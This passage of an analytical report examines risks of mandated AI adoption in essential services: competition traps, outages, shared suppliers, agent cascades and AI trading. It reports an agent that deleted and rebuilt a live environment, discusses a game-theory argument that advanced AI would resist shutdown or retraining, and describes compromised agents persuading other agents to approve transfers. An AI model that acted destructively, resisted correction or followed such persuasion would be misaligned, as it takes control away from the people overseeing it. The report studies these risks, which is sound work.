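| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

Foreseeing the outcome doesn't help a firm acting alone. Once nine firms have adopted, the tenth loses 4.5 if it holds out and only 2 if it adopts too. A single owner of all ten firms would never adopt, because each adoption would bring in 3 and cost 5.

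More generally, let b be the gain from adopting, c the loss that each adoption adds to every firm, and n the number of firms. Each firm adopts if b is greater than c, and all of them are then worse off than before if b is less than n × c. With ten firms and a gain of 3, the trap exists when c is between 0.3 and 3.

Nobody has measured c for AI in power, water or banking. The example shows that competition can push firms into harmful adoption, but not that it has done so. It assumes that each firm keeps its gain of 3 once everyone has adopted. If part of that gain came from taking rivals' customers, the firms would end up below −2.

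### From a deadline to an outage

The closest case to an outage caused by a mandated AI tool happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Engineers let the tool, an agent called Kiro, make changes to a system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected a cost calculator that customers use, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, which condenses an Ars Technica article. Tech Brew (2026) greatly overstated the fault when it wrote that Kiro "took down AWS".

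AWS denies that the AI was to blame. It told The Stack, a technology news site, that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Even if this is true, the mandate may still be partly to blame. A company that wants most of its developers to use an agent every week should first check what the agent could delete with their permissions. But none of these reports shows that the engineer used Kiro because of the 80% goal, so the mandate's part in the outage is unproven.

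Amazon's shopping site also failed in March 2026, and more than 22,000 users reported problems. Tech Brew cites an internal document linking one store outage to Q, another Amazon coding assistant. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Amazon's statement that only one of the incidents it was reviewing related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a wider survey, which suggests that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. The survey covers AI code in general, so it does not measure the effect of mandates.

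An imposed date could cause failures in several ways, and some have much better evidence than others.

**Operators cut testing short.** Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers that his department was "blowing up", according to a report from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education. He also ordered officials to define measures of how fast they deploy AI. Ars Technica (2026) reported that an Amazon briefing note listed new uses of generative AI, with safeguards "not yet fully established", among the factors behind the company's incidents. Both cases suggest that organisations are adopting AI faster than they check it, though neither proves that more testing would have prevented a particular failure.

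Better evidence that haste causes outages comes from a different kind of deadline, the need to fix security flaws before attackers use them. AI tools have been uncovering these flaws quickly, and *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the hurried repairs caused system failures in November 2026. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also links that month's outages to technical faults at a time of faster bug discovery. Nobody had ordered the IT teams involved to adopt AI, but they could not choose when to make the repairs.

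**The fallback is removed before the replacement has been shown to work.** Britain's switch to digital phone lines, described in the previous section, is an example from outside AI. In 2023, some telecare alarms, which older and disabled people use to call for help, failed after phone companies moved their owners to digital lines. The companies paused forced moves, and the industry later postponed the deadline for the switch from the end of 2025 to January 2027.

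For AI, this step is supported mostly by argument. In the opinion article *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026) blames the November outages on executives who replaced veteran developers with AI-written code. Hurried repairs are a competing explanation. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon reportedly denies.

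Microsoft's business email service failed for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, and engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages while trying to understand why. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) does not attribute the failure to AI. The company had shed thousands of workers over the previous year, and it now plans to use more AI agents to diagnose faults, aiming to resolve global incidents within an hour. The agents may well help, but if engineers then get less practice at diagnosis, they could lose skills and find it harder to cope the next time the agents fail.

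**A shared deadline can expose every operator to the same fault at once.** Suppose a new model has a fault that appears only after three weeks of use. If 100 utilities adopt it five a month, the fault affects the first five, and the other 95 can wait for a correction. If all 100 must switch on the same day, it affects all of them. No documented outage yet shows a government's AI deadline having this effect.

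**Staff comply on paper or work around the system.** An employee can meet a token quota by asking a model to summarise the same document repeatedly. A Chinese official can approach 70% by choosing a generous definition of a smart device. These examples are predictions based on how the targets work, but workarounds are well documented in hospitals. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues studied systems that require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient and another on the medicine before giving it. They found 15 types of workaround, such as keeping copies of patients' barcodes away from the patients, and 31 types of cause, including unreadable barcodes and dead batteries. Managers could have seen good scanning figures while nurses were bypassing the safety check.

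### The case for mandates

Delay can also do harm. Repairing a flaw may carry some risk, but a bank that waits six months to do it leaves the flaw open to attackers in the meantime. Hegseth's argument about military AI is similar, since rivals keep advancing while the United States tests its systems. How much weight his argument deserves depends on how much harm a failure would do, so a targeting system warrants a longer deadline than a tool that summarizes meetings.

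Common standards can also be safer than ten separate pilots. In the ten-firm example, suppose a firm can spend 1 on safeguards that cut the loss its adoption causes each firm from 0.5 to 0.2. The firm would not buy them, because it would save itself only 0.3, even though the ten firms together would save 3. If a regulator required every firm to buy the safeguards, each would end up with 3 − 1 − (10 × 0.2) = 0. That is the same as if no firm had adopted, and 2 more than under unregulated competition. If a shared standard cut the cost of the safeguards to 0.5, each firm would come out 0.5 ahead.

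A legal deadline can also help a manager get funding for upgrades, because someone who has struggled for years to replace old equipment can now say that the law requires it. Pendleton and colleagues argue that the momentum behind the AI buildout can help get resilience measures adopted, but only for a limited time. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future*, which draws on the case of Kurdistan, similarly argues that a public body should set conditions for emergencies, such as a drone strike that cuts connectivity, before it buys a system, because it has much less power to do so once the system is embedded.

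Older technologies offer some evidence about which mandates work. In 2008, after a train collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, the US Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically to prevent certain collisions and derailments. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but the railways were not ready and Congress extended it. They had the system working on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles, by the end of 2020. The federal regulator had to certify each railway's system. On most lines the equipment worked on top of the existing signals, so the railways could keep their old way of running trains.

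The US government also pushed hospitals to adopt electronic records, paying them from 2011 to use certified products and later penalising those that did not. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found in 2017 that adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose only from 0.1 points to 3.3. The comparison is good evidence that the payments and penalties sped up adoption, but not that the records made patients safer. Many doctors complained about the extra clerical work.

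The railway mandate is the better of the two models for essential services. Congress specified what the equipment had to prevent, the regulator checked that it did so, and the deadline was extended when the work was not finished. Hegseth's 30-day rule and Amazon's weekly-use goal are targets for how quickly or widely people use AI, which an organisation can meet without making anything work better. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly as AI models change much faster than train braking systems. But a regulator could copy the railway conditions without waiting for more evidence.

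### When the AI is the one without a choice

Forced integration can also mean compelling the AI system itself to serve. A water plant's dosing model has no plans that this could frustrate. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers systems of roughly human ability or above that can pursue long-term goals, some of which their owners do not share. Such a system would be property under present law, and its owner could delete or retrain it at will with the support of the police and courts. The system would therefore have a reason to resist, whether or not it was conscious.

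Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a game between humans and AI. Each side can either "attack" the other or "ignore" it and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

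Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI ignores them, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have gotten 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leads to a worse result for both.

Threatening the AI with punishment would change little, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. Promising never to delete it would not help much either, because humans might break the promise as the AI grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In their model, each exchange gives each side 3 units of value. After 1,667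 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than either could have won by attacking at the start.

That total leaves out the chance that trade will end early. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they ignore discounting, or counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds would be needed. But if each round has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total is 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, however long the two sides plan to trade, which is less than the payoff from attacking. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the argument requires both sides to expect a long relationship. Even if AIs have rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to be the only one at peace. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, as a signal that humans mean to cooperate.

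The AI must also want something that humans can supply. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why a superior AI might hire people. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Mohseni (2026) replies in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that comparative advantage is not enough. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for people will give up, at most, a share of resources equal to the share of its output that it would lose without them.

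Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is also enough to sustain the work they do for the AI. A deal can leave both sides better off if the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, but not if it would lose only 5%, whatever rights the law grants. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails against an AI so powerful that it doesn't need humans and they can't threaten it. The disagreement is over how soon AI might reach that point. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable.

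AI rights could also deepen human dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that AI labour could weaken human workers' bargaining power and become too fast and complex for people to oversee. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation for AI agents and considers the objection that this would speed up the process. It replies that the remedies are political, since people could still vote and regulate AI. But voters may hesitate to restrict systems that keep their water and payments running. Mohseni's model suggests a similar problem, because humans' bargaining position weakens the more they would lose if cooperation broke down.

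Salib and Goldstein themselves raise the danger of a "point of no return", after which society could no longer agree to withdraw the rights. They expect people would unite to override the rights if AI did something frightening enough. They also suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving their own abilities without human oversight. Such a ban might slow an AI's growth in power, but it would not restore a utility's manual controls.

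Critics including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, fear that giving AI systems rights would make them harder to shut off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon 2026) argues that US law could allow an off-switch even if some future AI systems counted as persons in the way humans do. The paper distinguishes deleting a system from suspending it with its state saved, and compares suspension to quarantine or pretrial detention. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose raise less difficulty, because a state can already dissolve a corporation. But even if a court approved a suspension within an hour, a hospital that depended on the system would still need another way to treat its patients.

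## Shared suppliers and failures that spread

A hospital that loses its AI system can send patients to another hospital nearby, unless that hospital has lost the same system. How often both fail at once depends on how many companies supply AI to essential services and how easily one failure causes another.

### How few suppliers there are

A water company rarely buys AI directly from the firm that trained the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it for a particular job, and the user puts it to work. The user answers to the regulator for the result but may not know what can go wrong. Developers may keep a model's weaknesses confidential or be unaware of them, and some faults appear only when several companies' components are used together. As a result, customers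 of rival software firms may share a model without knowing it.

The cloud market is the easiest part of the chain to measure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). In the third quarter, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, entered the top ten for the first time. These figures cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to where AI runs.

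Figures for models are older and less reliable. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what companies spent on direct access to large language models. Market shares can change a lot in a year. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of financial firms, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022.

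Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and it makes the leading AI processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google. If TSMC halted production, installed chips would keep working, so models already running could continue. Operators would notice the effects over months, as they failed to get replacements or extra capacity, whereas a cloud failure can stop a service within minutes.

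Counting suppliers at only one level of the supply chain can also make a service look safer than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. If a bank uses Claude and keeps ChatGPT in reserve, both might depend on the same group of data centres.

Models that share no data centre can still fail together. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of one widely used model from correlated failures of several models with similar training data or designs. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues looked for such correlations across more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Buying from a second developer therefore helps, but by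 less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

### Twenty utilities and one model

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Suppose each of twenty utilities uses an AI model that is faulty on 1% of days. If each has its own model and the faults are independent, the chance that exactly k utilities fail on a given day is

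C(20, k) × 0.01<sup>k</sup> × 0.99<sup>20−k</sup>,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities out of twenty. Adding this up for k = 5 and above gives about 1.4 in a million, or once in about 2,000 years. If all twenty use the same model, they all fail together on 1% of days, which is three or four days a year.

| Utilities failing on the same day | Separate models, independent faults | One shared model |
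|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 66 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| At least 2 | 6 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| At least 3 | once in about 3 years | 3.65 days a year |
| At least 4 | once in about 64 years | 3.65 days a year |
| At least 5 | once in about 2,000 years | 3.65 days a year |
| All 20 | practically never | 3.65 days a year |

Both columns average 73 failures a year across the twenty utilities, so a regulator who examined each utility separately would see no difference between the two cases. With a shared model, there are far fewer days with any failures. But utilities help each other in emergencies by lending crews, equipment and power, and when all twenty fail on the same day, none has any to spare.

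Real systems usually fall between the two columns. Suppose a tenth of each utility's faults come from something all twenty share, such as a cloud provider. All twenty then fail together on 0.1% of days, or about once in three years. Nuclear engineers estimate this shared fraction when they judge whether a plant's spare pumps would work if the main ones failed, because even a small fraction can account for nearly all the risk of every pump failing at once.

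Utilities still have a reasonable case for sharing a supplier. A supplier with twenty customers can afford more testing than twenty small suppliers, so its model may fail less often. If harm rises in proportion to the number of utilities down, any improvement in reliability makes the shared model the better choice. But if harm rises with the square of that number, so that two failures on one day do four times the harm of one, the shared model has to fail about 17 times less often to do no more harm than separate models. Nobody knows how steeply harm rises for AI failures in water or power, and the rate surely differs between an overbilling error and a loss of supply.

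### How one failure causes others

In a cascade, one failure causes another, whereas the twenty utilities in the example fail together without causing one another's failures. For instance, a power cut stops a telephone exchange, and without telephones a water company can't reach its repair crews.

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes n others on average, those cause n<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. If n is less than 1, the expected total, including the first, is

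1 + n + n<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − n).

At n = 0.5 the expected total is 2, and at n = 0.9 it is 10. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95, which might come from connecting a few more systems, doubles it to 20. When n is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until there are no systems left to fail.

A good safety record is weak evidence about n. If n is 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of first failures cause no others. Most of the rest stop early, and a few very large cascades raise the average to 10 failures per cascade. An operator could see a dozen small incidents and wrongly conclude that its systems were well separated. Shared suppliers make the problem worse, because a common-mode failure starts many cascades at once. If twenty utilities fail together and n is 0.5, the expected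 total is 40 failures, provided there are enough other systems to fail.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply both ideas to fleets of AI agents built on one foundation model. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They measure risk by the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. In their main example, each agent does 0.15 units of harm on average through its own errors. A fault in the shared model occurs 3% of the time and adds 1 unit to every agent's harm.

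In a very large fleet the agents' own errors average out, so harm per agent is almost always either 0.15 or, when the shared model fails, 1.15. The shared model fails in 3% of cases, all of which fall within the worst 5%. These failures make up three-fifths of the worst 5%, so the average harm per agent in that group is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. A bank can't reduce this figure by adding agents the way a lender reduces risk by making many small loans. Without the shared fault, the figure would fall to 0.15 as the fleet grew.

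Nagaraj and Lee calculate a cascade's branching ratio by multiplying the average number of other agents each agent connects to by the chance that a compromise passes along each connection. With an average of 20 connections and a 4% chance on each, the ratio would be 0.8. When the ratio is below 1, a compromise that starts with one agent reaches only a handful of others, but at 2 it can reach about 80% of the fleet. Splitting that fleet into four groups with no connections between them would limit the damage to 20%, although an attacker who can start in all four groups at once could still reach 80%.

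Agents can also spread failures by persuading one another. An agent controlled by an attacker might give another a plausible reason to approve a transfer, and the second agent would approve it with its own valid permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add the ratio for persuasion to the technical ratio. A fleet with a technical ratio of 0.8 looks safe because it is below the threshold of 1, but if persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. Adding the ratios assumes that an agent that has only been persuaded also spreads the technical fault. If it doesn't, the larger ratio determines whether an outbreak can spread, and this fleet stays below the threshold.

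Using different models might not be enough either. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the agents share no model, but they defer to one another more when conditions are bad, and this alone makes their errors rise together. Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption about deference a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it yet.

Nagaraj and Lee's main policy claim is that only prevention or less sharing, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of irreversible harm from a shared model. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer can never stop an irreversible action in time. The assumption is false for large payments that a bank holds for ten minutes before releasing. The claim is more convincing for trades on an exchange, which complete in a fraction of a second. All the numbers are illustrative, and they say that estimating them from real systems is the main unsolved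 problem.

### Electricity and AI

Data centres need electricity, and grid companies increasingly use AI, some of which runs in data centres. In *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, Collins (2026) cites forecasts that data centres could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028 and 14% of Canada's by 2030. Collins also warns that backup supplies such as diesel generators can power a data centre for hours, but not for the days or weeks a major grid failure could last. Fuel deliveries would keep the generators running longer, but they would be harder to arrange during a widespread blackout.

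Data centres can also disturb the power grid that supplies them. On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, and the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds. The grid then lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability.

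The data centres disconnected themselves from the grid. Their protective equipment counted the voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, switched the sites to backup power. Staff then had to reconnect some sites by hand. The disconnection left the grid with too much electricity, whereas operators routinely prepare for the sudden loss of a power station, which leaves too little. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to disconnect equipment that normally holds the voltage up. There was no blackout, but this was a textbook common-mode event because dozens of sites had similar settings, which made sense for each site's own computers.

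NERC concluded that grid planners had not prepared for losing so much demand at once. In September 2025 it sent the industry a formal alert recommending how to study, connect and operate very large loads. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has calculated that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could push the grid's frequency past a safe limit. That threshold is less than twice the Virginia loss, and developers are planning single sites of several thousand megawatts.

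The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through excess voltage. Power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which raised the voltage further and made more plants disconnect, and most of the peninsula lost power in under two minutes. During that time the branching ratio was well above 1. Data centres did not cause the blackout, but if a large group of them disconnected from a grid already close to its upper voltage limit, they would also raise the voltage.

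The evidence that grids depend on AI is much weaker. Nobody has published how many control rooms would struggle without it or how many of their models run in outside data centres. No known blackout has started or lasted longer because a grid operator lost an AI system. The dependence would become circular if operators needed a remote model to restore power and the model's data centre couldn't run until that power returned. A grid company can avoid this by keeping essential models on its own computers, with their own backup power.

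### Outages so far

The largest common-mode failure in recent computing began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure did not involve generative AI. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Microsoft estimated that the fault hit fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but these included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

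| Failure | Duration | Reach | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs | About 8.5 million computers | Faulty security update |
| Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | Users reported problems at thousands of companies | Clash between two automated programs |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | About 8 hours | Airlines, retailers and Microsoft's own services | Faulty configuration change |
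| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in all | Many large websites, including X and ChatGPT | Oversized data file |
| Anthropic's Claude, 2 March 2026 | Several hours | Thousands of user reports | Login and website faults amid heavy demand |

The Amazon failure is a well-documented cascade. Two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses worked on the same record at the same time and together erased the address of a widely used database. Engineers restored the address in about three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers had built up more work than it could clear. Then some of the equipment that spreads traffic between servers began to fail its health checks. The follow-on failures lasted roughly four times as long as the original.

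The Cloudflare failure involved a machine-learning model but was not caused by an error in the model's output. Cloudflare passes traffic to websites and uses the model to judge which visitors are automated programs. A change to a database doubled the size of the file that lists the model's inputs, and the software that loads the file crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit. A count of "AI-related outages" could reasonably include or exclude this case, so such counts deserve some suspicion. AI's role is openly disputed in Amazon's Kiro incident and in the outages of November 2026, both covered in the previous section.

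The failure at Anthropic mostly inconvenienced people using the chatbot. The company said early on that the interface businesses use to connect their own software was still working. But even a less dramatic failure can cause trouble for an operator that relies on AI services all the time. A supplier that promises 99.5% availability can be down for nearly 44 hours a year and still keep its promise. The water plant with twelve hours of storage would be safe if that downtime were spread over short outages, but not if it came all at once.

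Outage figures also miss failures in which the model keeps responding but its outputs get worse. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation. A lender's model may go on scoring every loan application on time while its scores get steadily worse, because the applicants have changed or the supplier has altered the model. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds would not detect the problem.

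In September 2025 Anthropic, a major AI supplier, explained that three separate bugs had reduced the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of one model's requests to servers set up for a different kind of task. The company took some time to find the causes after users began complaining, partly because the faults affected only some of them. If a fault made answers slightly worse for every customer, a bank comparing itself with rivals that use the same supplier would see nothing unusual.

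### When a supplier fails, raises its prices or is cut off

A model can work perfectly and still become unavailable because its supplier runs out of money. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It was spending about two dollars for each dollar of revenue. A fast-growing company can do that for years if investors keep funding it, so the loss does not show that OpenAI is about to fail, but its customers depend partly on that funding continuing.

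An AI model can stay available after its supplier goes bankrupt, because administrators usually try to sell a business that has paying customers. If OpenAI went bankrupt, a rival or a cloud company would probably want to buy its business. A small supplier's bankruptcy is more likely to interrupt service. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to help customers build apps and had Microsoft among its investors, collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash.

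Several suppliers could also run into financial trouble at the same time. Collins reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that AI companies increasingly invest in the firms that buy their products. If demand fell short of expectations, companies that cut their spending would reduce the revenue of others. An operator with contracts with two AI firms has some protection against a bug at one of them, but much less against a slump that hits both.

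A supplier whose customers can't easily leave may raise its prices. After the chip and software company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many companies use to run their servers, the telephone company AT&T told a court in 2024 that Broadcom had proposed increasing its annual bill by 1,050%. The two companies later settled. AI customers are in a better position for now, because cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading firms can charge. But this competition also makes it harder for those firms to cover their costs, so customers may face a greater risk that their supplier goes bankrupt.

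Governments can also cause a supplier to cut off its customers. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a large Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner was operating lawfully in India and had paid for its licences. It sued, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

The most important case for AI is the dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). When talks failed in February 2026, the government declared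 Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label restricts contractors as well as the military, so firms with no part in the dispute had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

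The Pentagon and Anthropic each had reason to worry about depending on the other. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work. A hospital or bank could have the same fear about any supplier that can change a model remotely. An orderly departure can also take months. President Trump originally allowed six months to phase Claude out, and the removal was still under way at the time of the September ruling, seven months after the dispute began. A utility that lost its supplier overnight would have no transition period unless its contract provided one.

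### What happens if everyone has to switch

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole conference, Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier considers the loss of a major AI supplier from the point of view of central banks. He argues that dependence on AI reinforces itself. As people delegate more work to AI, AI firms learn more from their requests and the product improves, which encourages people to delegate even more. Meanwhile, the older skills and equipment decay, as in the earlier example of the water company.

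Brunnermeier's financial example is cash. As people pay by card and phone, banks close cash machines and depots, and nobody could rebuild that network quickly after a cyberattack on digital payments. During the Iberian blackout, card payments failed and shoppers needed cash. Several central banks therefore keep emergency supplies of cash. Private companies have little reason to pay for a fallback that mostly benefits others, so he expects that governments will have to provide it. That is harder when the technology is foreign and no domestic body could run a replacement.

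Concentration makes this worse, he argues, because the prices, terms and outages of a few firms then affect everybody at once. He wants regulators to act early to keep it cheap for customers to switch between AI suppliers and model versions. He also proposes a new stress test, an exercise in which central banks assess how banks would cope with a severe event. The test would assume that a widely used model fails, is compromised or is suddenly withdrawn. Banks would have to show that they could switch to a rival model or an earlier version and keep critical functions running.

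Brunnermeier describes his scenarios as speculative and does not estimate how likely they are. The stress test would be useful even if they are unlikely, because nobody currently knows how banks would perform. However, an earlier version of a model is a weaker fallback than it sounds, because it may run in the same data centres and contain the same flaw. If the supplier has gone out of business or a government has cut off access to it, every version it hosts becomes unavailable.

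If a bank's AI supplier fails, the bank can switch to a rival only if the rival has spare capacity. Suppose three suppliers carry 40%, 30% and 30% of banks' AI work, and each could take on a tenth more. If the largest fails, the other two can absorb only 6 of its 40 percentage points, leaving 85% of its work without a supplier. Spare capacity may be scarcer than that, since AI companies have been buying computing power as fast as they can get it. A regulator that asked banks one at a time whether they could switch would miss the shortage, because each could truthfully say yes.

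## How AI trading systems can amplify a market shock

AI systems can make a financial crisis worse through herding, which means many traders taking the same side of the market at the same time. This can happen even when every system is working as designed, every supplier is online, and nobody breaks a rule or intends any harm.

Suppose share prices fall 2% on bad news. Many funds use models trained on much the same market history, and these models respond to a sudden fall by reducing their shareholdings, so the funds sell within minutes of one another. Market makers buy at first, but as their unwanted holdings grow, they lower their bids or stop bidding. Liquidity falls, so the next sale lowers the price further, and the models respond by selling more.

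If each 1% fall triggers selling that lowers the price another 0.3%, the original 2% fall grows to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.9%, using the same formula as the branching ratio in the previous section. If thinner liquidity raises the response from 0.3 to 0.6, the total fall is 5%. Simultaneous selling does harm when the price overshoots, because anyone who has to sell that day gets less than the shares are worth. If the news justifies a 5% fall, fast selling only gets the price there sooner.

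Something like this happened on 6 May 2010, before trading firms used AI in its present form. According to the US regulators' joint report, an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, and other buyers withdrew. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, roughly 9%, but it regained most of the sudden drop within about twenty minutes. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped end the fall.

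### Why risk might grow faster than adoption

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, built a model of how AI could strengthen such a loop. The strength of the feedback is

r = φρβ / λ,

and the loss in a crash is multiplied by 1/(1 − r). The four quantities are:

- φ, the share of institutional investors that use AI to trade;
- ρ, how closely their AI systems' signals agree, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones;
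- β, how strongly a wrong price drags the true value after it;
- λ, price impact, or how far an order of a given size moves the price.

β is the least familiar of these. A company whose share price falls may have to pay more to borrow, which lowers its actual value. AI systems later retrain on data that include the effects of their own trades, so a fall they helped to cause looks like one they correctly predicted. If β is zero, r is also zero. In that case, investors who make the same mistakes would still make prices more volatile, but nothing would multiply the loss.

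Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and say these values put r between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so investors who would otherwise have lost 10% in a crash would lose between 11.8% and 15.4%.

The table applies the paper's formula at different levels of AI adoption, keeping ρ and β at the paper's estimates. The starting price impact of 0.5 at zero adoption is only illustrative, but it gives an r of about 0.26 at 70% adoption, well within the paper's range.

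| Investors using AI | r | Extra loss in a crash | Extra loss if price impact stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.08 | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 21% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.28 | 38% | 34% |
| 100% | 0.39 | 64% | 51% |

Doubling adoption from 50% to 100% triples the extra loss. The loss grows faster than adoption mostly because of the multiplier, since a stronger response enlarges the first round of selling and every later one. The rest of the acceleration comes from price impact (λ), which falls as adoption rises in the model. Market makers learn to anticipate AI orders that resemble one another, so each order moves the price less. Because r is calculated by dividing by λ, a smaller λ makes r larger.

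That last step is hard to accept. Meng and Chen describe it as a loss of market depth, but a market is deeper when orders move the price less. In 2010 the loop grew stronger because liquidity disappeared and each sale moved the price more. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on this step, since the last column of the table also rises faster than adoption.

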